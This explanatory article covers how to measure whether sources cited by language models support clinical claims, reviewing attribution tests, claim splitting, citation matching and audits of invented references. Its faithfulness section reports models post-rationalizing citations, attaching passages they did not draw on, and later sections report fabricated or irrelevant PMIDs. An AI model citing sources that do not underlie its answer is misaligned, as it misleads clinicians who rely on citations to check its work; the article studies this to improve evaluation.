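# Evidence traceability in clinical answers from language models: measuring whether sources support what is said

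## What it means for a source to support a clinical claim

Evidence traceability is the degree to which a reader can follow the claims in an answer to specific evidence that supports them. A claim here is one checkable clinical statement. The subject developed around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because doctors and patients now ask them medical questions and get fluent answers with citations. Some of those citations point to no real source, and others point to genuine papers that do not support the sentence that cites them.

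Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, gave three chatbots a simulated patient, a 68-year-old man with diabetes who had left the hospital a week earlier after an episode of acute heart failure. His ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out at each beat, was 45%. Suppose a model gives his doctor this (invented) answer about SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug that also treats heart failure:

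- SGLT2 inhibitors reduce hospital admissions for heart failure. *Link: the report of DAPA-HF, a 2019 trial.*
- Guidelines recommend them for patients like this one. *Link: a cardiology guideline.*
- Check kidney function before the first dose. *No link.*

A hurried reader might check only that both links open and both documents are genuine, and miss that DAPA-HF tested a single drug, dapagliflozin, while the sentence covers the whole class. The trial also enrolled only patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or lower, so this man would not have qualified. The doctor would also have to open the guideline to find out which edition it is and what it recommends at 45%. The advice about kidney function is sensible, but it has no linked source.

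### Recalled and retrieved citations

A model can write a citation from memory, generating the author, journal and year as it generates any other words, without looking up the paper. Qi and Pan asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5 flash, without any search tool, for three key trials of SGLT2 inhibitors in heart failure, with references. One of DeepSeek-R1's references did not exist, and most of the guidelines that Gemini cited dated from 2021 and 2022. DeepSeek-R1 also mixed up the hazard ratios (the relative risk on the drug) of two neighboring patient subgroups, 0.78 and 0.79. Checking the reference list would not catch this error. Each model had only one attempt at the question, so the results are examples of possible errors and provide little evidence of how often they occur.

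The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first searches a set of documents and the model answers from what the search finds. In the most common set-up, according to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, developers divide the source texts into chunks and convert each into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The software then fetches the chunks closest in meaning to the question and passes them to the model. *Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025) compares retraining a model to expanding a writer's memory, and RAG to giving the writer a regularly updated library.

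Retrieval greatly reduces invented references because the software links to documents it has fetched. In early 2024, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* that only 40% to 70% of the links that models wrote from memory worked, while GPT-4 with web search did not have this problem. Those models are long out of date, but a more lasting result from the study's evaluation pipeline, SourceCheckup, is that many claims in the web-search answers still lacked support.

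### Existence, support and adequacy

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, separate three questions that a reader can ask of any citation:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it support this particular claim?
- Is it adequate for this person's situation and for what they intend to do?

A working link or database entry is usually enough to establish that a source exists. Establishing that it supports a claim requires someone to compare the claim with the source's content. Judging whether the source is adequate also requires information about the study's design, date and population, and the standing of whoever issued it. Peng and Feng argue that citations, as usually displayed, often establish only that the source exists, and sometimes not even that.

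A source can exist without supporting a claim, and a chatbot can name the wrong source while linking to a page that does support the claim. In *Prompt matters*, a 2024 evaluation of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, two reviewers recorded whether each source was genuine and, separately, whether it contained the information. In one of their four categories, the link did not lead to the source the chatbot had named, but the linked page did contain the information.

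Unlike support, adequacy depends on the patient. DAPA-HF supports the claim that dapagliflozin reduced admissions among patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or lower, whoever is asking. Whether the trial is good enough evidence for treating a man with an ejection fraction of 45% is a clinical judgment on which competent cardiologists might disagree.

### The attribution test

Much of the work on measuring support builds on *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which presents a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Under AIS, a claim *s* is attributable to *P*, the passage that the system offers as its source, if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the statement "According to *P*, *s*". Wu and colleagues paraphrase the test as whether a human reviewer would agree that the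 claim is true, given the source. In both versions, the person judging the claim takes the source as it stands and does not assess whether it is right.

For a sentence inside a longer answer, the full definition has four conditions:

1. The system provides *P* along with the sentence.
2. A reader can interpret the sentence in its context.
3. The meaning of the sentence, once spelled out, is a statement that can stand alone.
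4. That statement passes the "according to" test, read as of a particular time.

Clinical answers often use pronouns and leave words out, so a claim has to be spelled out before anyone can check it against a source. For example, "Stop it before surgery" has to become "patients should stop dapagliflozin before surgery." The time of the claim also matters, because the meaning of a phrase like "current guidelines" changes every few years.

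Rashkin and colleagues turned the definition into a two-stage task for trained annotators. The annotators first read the output without the source and recorded whether they could understand it. Hiding the source kept them strict, because readers who can see it can unconsciously fill in what a vague sentence leaves out. The annotators then saw the source and judged whether it fully supported all of the information in the output. A single unsupported part, missing piece of context or slightly altered detail was enough to fail the whole output. Five annotators judged each example, and the majority verdict counted.

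This standard is strict support, which requires a source to support every part of a claim. The first sentence of the invented answer fails it because DAPA-HF establishes the effect for one drug and the sentence is about a class of drugs. The sentence might pass under lenient support, which requires a source to support only some parts of the claim. Choices like this one could explain a large share of the disagreement between published scores.

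Two features of the original test need care in medicine. Rashkin and colleagues did not assess factual truth or source quality, because they assumed that developers could choose trustworthy sources and that other measures could assess them. They also let annotators flag any source that was hard to understand without expert knowledge, and they excluded flagged items from the scores. Many trial reports would be hard for non-experts to understand, so clinical evaluations use clinicians or specially trained annotators as reviewers.

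Clinical expertise can make support harder to judge. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to assume nothing beyond what the text conveyed, but a cardiologist cannot forget that dapagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor. Using that knowledge to read the sentence seems harmless. But if she accepts a claim about the whole class because she remembers trials of other SGLT2 inhibitors, she has judged whether the claim is true, not whether the source supports it. This distinction is clear in principle but probably hard to apply consistently across hundreds of claims in an afternoon.

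### Correctness, completeness and faithfulness

A claim can be true even if the source it cites does not support it. Suppose an answer says that dapagliflozin reduces the risk of worsening heart failure in patients with an ejection fraction above 40%, and cites DAPA-HF. The claim is true, since a later trial, DELIVER, tested the drug in those patients and found a benefit. But DAPA-HF enrolled none of them, so it does not support the claim. An evaluator who scored only correctness would pass the claim, even though a doctor who followed the link would find nothing about such patients.

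The reverse case, in which a source supports an outdated claim, is more dangerous. A hypothetical guideline from before DELIVER might state that no drug has been shown to reduce admissions in this group. An answer that repeated the statement and cited the guideline would be fully supported but out of date, and a doctor who acted on it might withhold a useful treatment. A support score cannot detect this problem, which belongs under adequacy.

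Completeness concerns what an answer leaves out. Workum and colleagues place it under accuracy in their checklist for clinical use, next to factual correctness, and list traceability as a separate item. An answer can cite every claim correctly and still omit an important contraindication, so coverage of expected clinical points is a different measurement from traceability. Citations can also be incomplete. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an answer that has citations for the title of a novel but none for the fact the question was about.

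Faithfulness concerns whether the model used the source. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model can also answer from memory and then attach whichever passage looks like a match, which they call post-rationalization. Some systems do this by design, generating the whole answer before searching for sources.

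Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated, with a small open model, the experiment that Wallat and colleagues had used to detect this. The model answered general-knowledge questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. The model switched its citation to the altered passage 9% to 15% of the time on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 3% of the time on a set based on web pages.

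Wallat and colleagues had reported post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations. They used a much larger model, had no control condition and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Neither experiment used clinical questions.

Faithfulness, meaning whether the model actually drew on the passage it cites, arguably matters little to a doctor checking a single claim, because a passage that establishes the claim does so however the model came to cite it. Wallat and colleagues see more at stake in fields like medicine, where the documents are complex and support is hard to verify. Faithfulness also matters for later answers, because a model that relies on memory may keep giving an old recommendation after a new guideline is added to the library, and cite the nearest matching passage.

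Researchers use different terms for what this section calls support, which can confuse readers. Wallat and colleagues call it "citation correctness", and others call it "faithfulness".

### Sources, judges and agreement

A **cited source** is a document, passage or record entry named in the answer as evidence. An **implied source** is not named in the answer, but a reader would expect the claim to be based on it, as with a guideline or the patient's own record. Implied sources come up often. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review, found that models often gave no references unless the user asked for them. A claim without a citation automatically fails the first of the four AIS conditions, so anyone who wants to test it further has to supply the source.

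**Entailment** is the relation in which one text, if true, makes a claim true. The usual labels are *entails*, *neutral* and *contradicts*. The difference between *neutral* and *contradicts* matters in medicine because a source that gives a different dose is a worse problem than one that doesn't mention a dose. A **judge** is an automated model that decides whether a source supports a claim. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes two kinds. AutoAIS uses an entailment model for the Rashkin test. AttrScore, a language model with additional training, also distinguishes claims that go beyond the source from claims that contradict it.

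**Precision** and **recall** each have two meanings here. For citations, precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and recall is the share of all claims that have a supporting citation. For a judge, precision is the share of its "supported" verdicts that expert reviewers confirm, and recall is the share it marks "supported" out of all the claims that experts consider supported.

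**Cohen's kappa** measures the agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each mark 90% of claims as supported, they will agree on 82% of claims by chance alone. An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

### Why clinicians and regulators care

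Some physicians interviewed in the United States and the Netherlands for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said they checked a model's references to validate its output, and that this gave them a sense of security. That security is justified only if the sources support the output. Peng and Feng suggest that when verification takes a lot of effort, the mere presence of citations may prompt readers to stop checking.

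US law adds a more formal motive. Decision-support software falls outside the definition of a medical device if it meets four statutory criteria. The fourth requires that the software be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets this criterion in its nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026). The FDA recommends that developers identify the underlying sources and make them available to the user, for instance practice guidelines "with the date or version". The invented answer links to a guideline without giving the edition, so it would fall short of this recommendation.

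In FDA's worked examples, a program that ranks cancer drugs can meet the criterion if, among other things, it identifies the full reports of the studies behind the ranking, summarizes the strength of each study and shows which ones best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments fails because the user cannot get the full reports or tell which studies fit the patient. FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions, citing automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, and the likelihood that the professional won't have time to review anything. Software that makes recommendations to patients does not qualify either.

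These recommendations address whether a professional *can* review the evidence. FDA does not specify how often a cited source must support the claim attached to it, and a product could display every trial report in full but still cite the reports for the wrong sentences.

Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. FDA (2026) had issued a discussion paper on such devices on August 18, with comments open until October 19, and describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. In October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers are pressing FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the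 companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them.

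## Splitting an answer into claims and pairing them with sources

FDA's guidance does not specify how often a cited source must support its claim. To measure this, evaluators have to decide what counts as one claim and which source to check it against. These choices can change the same answer's score by tens of percentage points.

### From an answer to a list of claims

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, put 222 clinical questions, written from four heart and diabetes guidelines, to fourteen models. Each citation marker had to contain a quotation from a guideline. Their software turns an answer into a list of claims in five steps:

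1. Remove headings, bullets and other formatting, which a sentence splitter might count as sentences.
2. Remove the citation markers and record where each one stood.
3. Split the remaining text into sentences.
4. Drop anything shorter than 15 characters.
5. Have a language model pick out the sentences that state a clinical claim, and discard the rest.

Citation markers have to be removed before the answer is split into sentences, because periods in the quotations they contain would cause breaks in the wrong places. The markers' recorded positions later show which sentence each citation belongs to.

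For the last step, Zhang and colleagues define a claim as a complete statement of a checkable assertion, recommendation or threshold for which a reader would expect a citation. The filter discards background remarks, transitions, questions, fragments and refusals, such as a statement that the guidelines contain no answer. The definition is partly subjective, since a cardiologist and a patient would probably expect citations for different statements.

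### Sentences or single facts

That study uses whole sentences as its units. In SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 break answers into smaller statements. One sentence in an answer about hemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body absorbs too much iron, said that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with two copies of a particular gene variant had documented disease from iron overload. GPT-4 split it into two claims, one for each sex. If the cited page gives only the men's figure, the men's claim passes and the women's fails. The unsplit sentence fails under strict support and passes under lenient support.

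Suppose that this sentence belongs to an invented three-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Facts in it | Facts the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| Disease rates in men and women | 2 | 1 |
| How doctors confirm the diagnosis | 1 | 1 |
| Treatment and follow-up | 4 | 3 |

Scored by single facts, the answer gets 5 out of 7, or 71%. Scored by sentences, it gets 1 out of 3 (33%) under strict support and 3 out of 3 under lenient support. The fact score can also be lower than the strict sentence score. If the source supported everything in the first two sentences and nothing in the third, the fact score would be 43% and the sentence score 67%.

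Strict scoring by sentence penalizes long sentences. If each fact had an independent 90% chance of support, a one-fact sentence would pass 90% of the time and a four-fact sentence 66% of the time. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern for claude-opus-5, where the share of fully supported claims fell from 59% for claims under 25 words to 28% for claims of 35 words or more.

Splitting an answer into smaller units shows which part of a sentence lacks support. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of claim splitting for fact-checking, found that splitting helped most on dense scientific claims that combine two or three facts, and that splitting too far added noise. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that checks clinical text written by language models against patients' records. The system's verdicts matched clinicians' 92.7% of the time on whole sentences and 88.8% on single facts. Agreement may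 have been higher on sentences partly because the system also stored the records as sentences or single facts, and a given number of sentences held about 2.2 times as much information as the same number of single facts.

A clinical judgment often rests on several facts. For example, an answer might give a patient's potassium as 5.8, give 5.0 as the upper limit of normal, and advise stopping a drug. Each part could be right on its own even if the advice does not follow from the numbers. For this reason, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) regrouped 5,755 single facts from medical answers into 2,524 "snippets" in *MedSNIP*. They merged facts when the answer listed properties of one subject, linked causes or conditions in a chain, or gave a conclusion with its premises. They kept a fact separate when it could stand alone, when the topic changed, or when facts about the same subject did not add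 up to one judgment. Keeping facts separate also prevents a false statement from being overlooked among true ones.

Across three datasets, checking snippets caught false statements at least as well as checking single facts and needed 24% to 73% fewer calls to the checking model. Among the merged groups, the gain was largest for causal and conditional chains. The checkers tested whether statements were true, so the result may not carry over fully to citations. For example, a snippet that joins clauses with different citations would have to keep every citation.

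*The Warrant Gap* (2026), another fact-checking study, cites the idea of "molecular facts", which are as small as possible while still making sense on their own. This seems a sensible target for citation checking, though it leaves a lot to the splitter's judgment.

### Restoring what splitting removes

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of errors that general-purpose splitters make on medical advice. In one example, the patient was told that if the tests were rare or uncommon, the doctors might recommend a specialist who knew them better. FActScore, a widely used method built for biographies, produced the claims "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon", neither of which the answer had asserted. It also produced "They may recommend that you see a specialist", without the condition.

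Dropping a condition from a claim can reverse the verdict on whether a source supports it. For example, "Halve the dose if kidney function is poor" might become "Halve the dose", which the source does not recommend for most patients. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues give the splitter the surrounding text and eight worked examples. They instruct it to keep conditions, replace vague references and turn commands into statements, because medical sources rarely contain sentences like "Take ibuprofen for your pain". *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, gives the splitter everything the model wrote since the last heading.

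It is less clear how much detail about the patient to put back into a claim. If the splitter adds that the patient is a 68-year-old man with an ejection fraction of 45% to the claim that dapagliflozin reduces admissions, the DAPA-HF report cannot support it, because the trial enrolled nobody with an ejection fraction that high. Without those details the claim passes, but the score doesn't reflect the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues leave the sentence as written and show the judge the question too, so the judge can see whom the claim is about.

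Iqbal and colleagues labeled each snippet twice, once for whether it was correct in general and once for whether it was correct for the specific patient or question. The labels differed for 124 snippets, or 4.9%, mostly in answers about a described patient. Annotators agreed less on the patient-specific label (kappa 0.47) than on the general one (kappa 0.66).

### How filtering changes the denominator

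The score's denominator excludes every claim that the splitter or filter drops. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the filter kept 536 of 549 sentences from gpt-5.4 but only 345 of 792 from claude-haiku-4.5. The smaller model often put its clinical content inside the quotations, so many sentences had too little left to count as claims once the software deleted the markers. The models' instructions included a warning against this, with an example in which only the words "Add" and "or" would remain.

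The judge found full support for 86 of claude-haiku-4.5's 345 claims, which is 25% of its claims but 11% of its 792 sentences. Neither figure is quite right, because some of the discarded sentences were probably filler and others held clinical advice that a reader would have seen. Reports should give the number of discarded sentences alongside the score for such a model.

Huang and colleagues ran three splitters on the same 300 answers, which a language model had expanded from doctors' replies on Reddit. They then checked the claims against passages from medical texts:

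| Splitter | Claims per answer | Valid claims in a manual check | Share of claims judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 | 65.2% |

FActScore's low result is probably due in large part to claims that no source could confirm, such as "I spoke to your doctor." VeriScore, which extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable, extracted none from 44 of the 300 answers, and the researchers left those answers out of its average. They attribute its slightly higher score to the smaller denominator, but dropping claims raises a score only if the dropped claims would have failed more often than the rest. The validity figures are rough because the manual check covered three answers.

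An answer can also yield no claims for a good reason. Wu and colleagues describe a model that responded to a question about sinusitis treatment by asking for the document the question referred to. An evaluator needs a rule for these cases, because an answer with no claims also has no unsupported claims.

### Checking the splitter

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract 330 statements from 72 answers, then asked a doctor to compare the statements with the answers. The doctor found all 330 in the answers, plus 6 that GPT-4 had missed, so GPT-4 extracted about 98% of the statements in this sample and invented none. This is reassuring, but it rests on one doctor and fairly short answers. The doctor also checked only whether statements were present or missing, so a statement could have passed even if GPT-4 had dropped a condition attached to it in the answer.

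Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FactEHR*, turn the two halves of this check into formulas based on entailment:

- fact precision = extracted facts that the original text entails / all extracted facts
- fact recall = original sentences that the list of facts entails / all original sentences

One study had four language models split 2,168 hospital notes, which are denser than chatbot answers, into individual facts. GPT-4o's fact precision was 97% to 99% depending on the type of note, and its recall was 78% to 89%, with GPT-4o itself judging entailment. Clinicians reviewed 20 of the decompositions and found only one complete. The number of facts extracted per sentence differed by up to 2.6 times between models. These models are now old, and newer ones may well miss less. It is still worth checking whether a splitter omits facts, even when those it extracts are accurate, because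 the final score does not show what was left out.

### Testing every claim against every source

Wu and colleagues pair each claim with each source in the answer, which gives *M* × *N* pairs for *M* claims and *N* sources. A claim passes if at least one source supports it. They chose this rule because they found it hard to tell which source was meant to support which claim. Some models put a footnote after each statement, and others listed their links at the end of a paragraph.

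The rule is lenient because it checks every claim against every source in the answer. The invented answer about SGLT2 inhibitors has three claims and two sources, so there are six pairs. Its advice to check kidney function has no link for a doctor to follow, but it would still pass if the guideline cited for a different sentence mentioned kidney function. The rule misses swapped citations for the same reason. Irrelevant sources do not lower the support score either, so Wu and colleagues separately report how many links support no statement.

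More sources also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 5% of sources that do not support a claim, and its errors are independent, an unsupported claim in an answer with five sources has a 23% chance of passing.

The rule is too harsh on claims that need two sources together, which fail because the judge is given one source at a time. For example, the unsplit hemochromatosis sentence would fail if one page gave the figure for men and another gave the figure for women.

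### Following the citation markers

Kartáč and colleagues instead use the layout of the answer to match claims to citations. A citation covers all the text back to the previous citation or blank line, and every claim in that stretch goes to the judge with the excerpts cited there. Their 1,200 stretches produced 4,986 claims, about four each. Text with no citation scores zero and isn't sent to the judge.

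This rule catches swapped and missing citations, but it can also penalize a source for not supporting claims it was never meant to support. If a paragraph opens with a remark about how common heart failure is and cites a drug trial two sentences later, the trial has to support the opening remark too. Because the judge reads all the excerpts for a stretch of text together, it misses a useless citation next to a good one.

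Zhang and colleagues use an adjustable **attribution window** to determine which claims a citation covers. A citation covers the *k* claims immediately before it, but none from before the previous citation. If an answer has two claims, a citation, three more claims and a second citation, then at *k* = 1 each citation covers only the claim next to it, and citation coverage is 2 out of 5. Coverage rises to 4 out of 5 at *k* = 2 and 5 out of 5 at *k* = 3. Sentences that the filter has discarded do not count toward *k*.

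Citation coverage in their study depended on *k* for some models and hardly at all for others:

| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 71.9% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| glm-4.7-flash | 66.1% | 78.4% | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 74.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The older gpt-4.1-mini tended to collect its citations at the end of the answer, so a narrow window counts most of the earlier claims as uncited. A wide window counts them as cited, including any that the citations were not meant to cover. For claude-haiku-4.5, widening the window soon stops helping. This model sometimes ended with an uncited summary, and a window that extends only backward from a citation cannot reach claims after the last one.

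Zhang and colleagues use *k* = 1 for their main results, which is fair because they told the models to place a marker after each claim. A commercial chatbot has had no such instruction, so *k* = 1 would partly measure where it places its markers. Anyone evaluating one would do better to report several values of *k*.

### Rewriting claims before looking for evidence

Even a correctly paired claim can be a poor search query for the passage that supports it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, published in August, describe three reasons for this in academic papers:

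- **Scope mismatch:** the sentence contains material that the cited paper is not expected to support.
- **Perspective mismatch:** the sentence describes the finding from a different point of view than the paper does.
- **Proposition entanglement:** the sentence combines several statements, and the search finds evidence for only some of them.

Their remedy, **claim normalization**, has a language model rewrite the sentence before the search. The model first keeps only the part that the citation marker covers. It then makes "The study" the subject, because models sometimes failed to connect a phrase like "Boyd and Ellison (2007) report" with the paper they were given. Finally, it joins the remaining statements with "and" in one sentence. As an invented example, "Since hospital beds are scarce, clinics now start dapagliflozin early, which McMurray and colleagues found to cut admissions and cardiovascular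 deaths" would become "The study found that dapagliflozin reduced admissions and reduced cardiovascular deaths."

He and colleagues tested this on citations that three experts had labeled as accurate, a minor error or a major error. They measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results across labels. All 18 models improved. The nine smaller fine-tuned models rose from an average of 0.44 to 0.56, and the nine large language models gained 0.10 on average. The comparison used each model's best result with and without normalization, but more set-ups included normalization, which slightly favors it. Still, all 18 models did best with the same kind of evidence, which a language model found by searching with the rewritten claim.

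Most of the gain came from using a language model to search, which raised the share of relevant sentences found from 50.1% to 64.4%. When the large language models had good evidence, it made no significant difference whether they judged the original claim or the automatically rewritten one.

The test set had only 144 citations, all from library and information science, and a single model did all the rewriting. For clinical use, a bigger worry is that rewriting the claim first can remove material that should be checked. It is fair to remove a scholar's added remark if the cited paper was never meant to support it, but in a clinical answer the extra material may be what the audit should catch, such as a dose or a patient group that the source never mentions. It might be safer to search with the rewritten claim but judge the original.

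Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, found that some claims and evidence still did not match after careful splitting with MedScore. In one of their examples, the claim is that adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, while the passage gives a dose of 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The claimed dose is within the passage's range for a 60-kilogram adult (300 to 600 mg) but below it for a 90-kilogram adult (450 to 900 mg). If the answer doesn't mention a weight, the judge has to assume one or mark the claim as unsupported.

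## Checking that the cited source exists and is fit to cite

Software can check that a source is real before anyone judges whether it supports a claim. It can look up a link, an identifier or a title without understanding the claim. Judging whether a real source is fit to cite is harder, because the paper may be retracted, out of date, about different patients or too weak to rely on.

### Looking up links, identifiers and titles

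Wu and colleagues counted a link as valid if the web server returned some text and status code 200, which means that the request succeeded. Only 40% to 70% of the links written from memory passed this test in early 2024. Because web pages can disappear, the researchers also looked for archived copies of a sample of the dead links. They found one for at most 6.5% of any model's links, which suggests that the models had invented most of the others.

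A working link is weak evidence that the cited source exists, because some sites return code 200 with an error page. Of the working links that the models wrote from memory, 44% to 68% supported nothing in the answer. Checking links also leaves out answers without any. GPT-4 with search gave no source in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for sources.

A PMID is easier to check because each number belongs to exactly one publication, and PubMed's public interface returns that publication's title, journal and subject headings. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) puts the lookup at under ten seconds. A DOI, the identifier that publishers register for an article, works much the same way.

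An author-year reference such as "Wolfe et al., 2016" does not identify a single publication. A PubMed search for it returns more than 600 results, and Ahmed and colleagues estimate that finding and checking the right paper takes two to five minutes. A neurologist might recognize the reference at once, since Wolfe was the first author of a well-known 2016 trial of thymus removal in myasthenia gravis. So a reference that software cannot match to a single paper may still be genuine.

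For references without a reliable identifier, software has to search by title. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, describe a tool that does this in four steps:

1. Split the reference into title, authors, year and any identifiers.
2. Search Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, three large catalogs of publications, for the closest title. If none has a good match, search the web.
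3. Have a language model compare the reference with the record and score the match from 0 to 10.
4. Turn the score into a label: exact, minor error (a real paper with some wrong details) or major error (no matching paper).

The tool accepts a record in step 2 only if the two titles are similar enough:

similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer title)

Here "edits" is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one title into the other. A small edit can change which drug a title names, so the comparison in step 3 is needed. For example, the made-up titles "Dapagliflozin in heart failure" and "Empagliflozin in heart failure" differ by two characters out of 30, so their similarity is 93%. The tool also runs a second check when an identifier leads to a real paper whose title looks nothing like the one in the reference.

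On 792 test references, the tool scored an F1 of 98 out of 100 for invented papers but 82 for minor errors, which are easy to confuse with harmless formatting differences. Its overall accuracy was 89%, compared with 75% for the best language model without web search and 83% with it, so asking a model whether a reference looks real is less reliable than looking it up. The references came from physics, and another model inserted the errors, so the tool might do better or worse on real clinical answers. Minor errors may also matter more in medicine, where a wrong year on a guideline can point to a different edition.

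### An audit of PubMed identifiers

Ahmed and colleagues ran the PMID check on five models. They wrote 36 clinical scenarios about three pairs of neuromuscular diseases that doctors can easily confuse, such as myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome. A specialist reviewed and refined 22 of the scenarios. All the models answered without a search tool.

Four of the models first answered without any instruction to cite, and none gave a relevant PMID. GPT-4.1 gave two PMIDs, both for papers in unrelated fields. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-v3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave none, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 89 author-year references instead. These results show little, because nobody had asked the models for identifiers.

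The researchers then told three models to cite specific PMIDs for every clinical claim:

| Model | Different PMIDs | Relevant | Real, but from another field | Non-existent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 88 (15.3%) | 455 (78.9%) | 34 (5.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 49 (11.8%) | 331 (79.8%) | 35 (8.4%) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 17 (10.4%) | 135 (82.8%) | 11 (6.7%) |

The low share of non-existent PMIDs is only weak reassurance, because PubMed holds tens of millions of records numbered roughly in sequence, and a made-up number of the right length will usually belong to some paper. The models probably did remember some identifiers, since random numbers would seldom belong to papers on neuromuscular research. But an evaluator who checked only whether each PMID existed would have passed more than 90% of these citations. Ahmed and colleagues argue that such citations are worse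 than none, because a doctor who spot-checks one will find a real paper and may not notice that it covers a different disease.

The audit counts each PMID once, however many claims cite it, so its percentages do not show what share of claims had a relevant citation. It also classifies each PMID without comparing it with any author or title the model gave alongside it. A citation that named the right trial but had the wrong PMID would therefore be classified the same way as one that was entirely invented.

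These results apply to models working from memory. Ahmed and colleagues built a system that gives the model facts from a database with the PMIDs already attached. All 203 PMIDs that the model cited were real and passed the relevance test. Ahmed and colleagues also point to DeepRare, which searches for evidence on rare diseases. Its developers report that physicians rated 95.4% of its references as accurate, but also list invented links among its recurring faults.

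### What the relevance test can miss

To decide whether a PMID was relevant, the software looked for keywords. According to the paper's supplement, it searched titles and subject headings for about a dozen keywords per disease pair, while the main text mentions only titles. Some keywords, such as "myasthenia" and "duchenne", are names of the diseases. Others are much broader:

- "Corticosteroid" would match a paper on asthma.
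- "Complement", the name of a group of immune proteins, would match one on kidney disease.
- "GBS" stands for Guillain-Barré syndrome, but also for group B streptococcus, a bacterium.
- "LEMS" stands for Lambert-Eaton syndrome, but if the software matches parts of words, it would also find it in "problems".

The test can also reject good sources. The list includes "ivig" but not "intravenous immunoglobulin", the treatment's full name. It also has no term for small-cell lung cancer, which often accompanies Lambert-Eaton syndrome, so the software could file a paper on screening for that cancer under the wrong field even if the model cited it for the right claim.

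These errors probably don't change the overall result. Half of Claude Opus 4.6's identifiers could be relevant only if the software had rejected about 200 relevant papers. Checking a random sample of 50 papers from each category by hand would give a reasonable estimate of the error rate.

A bigger problem is that a paper can pass the test even if it is about the wrong disease. Ahmed and colleagues' own system cited a paper on myasthenia gravis of the eye muscles for a claim about recovery from Guillain-Barré syndrome. That paper counted as relevant because it is about a neuromuscular disease.

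### Invented references in neurocritical care

Models make different errors when they have to write out full references. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. In March 2026, they gave each model one prompt per topic, with search turned off, asking for exactly ten papers from 2020 or later and telling the model not to invent any.

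Two experts checked all 300 references against PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and the DOI system, without knowing which model had produced each one. They agreed on 95.3% of the scores (kappa 0.91). They found errors in 55.0% of the references, and 28.3% did not exist.

| Model | Any error | Major error or invented | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 44% | 27% |
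| Grok-4 | 73% | 66% | 50% |

A major error means a wrong title, author, journal or year. The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks in the table, because each model answered only once per topic and errors tended to cluster within an answer. For example, Grok-4 made no errors on one topic but had errors in all ten references on two others. After adjusting for this clustering, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in invented references between Grok-4 and GPT-5.3.

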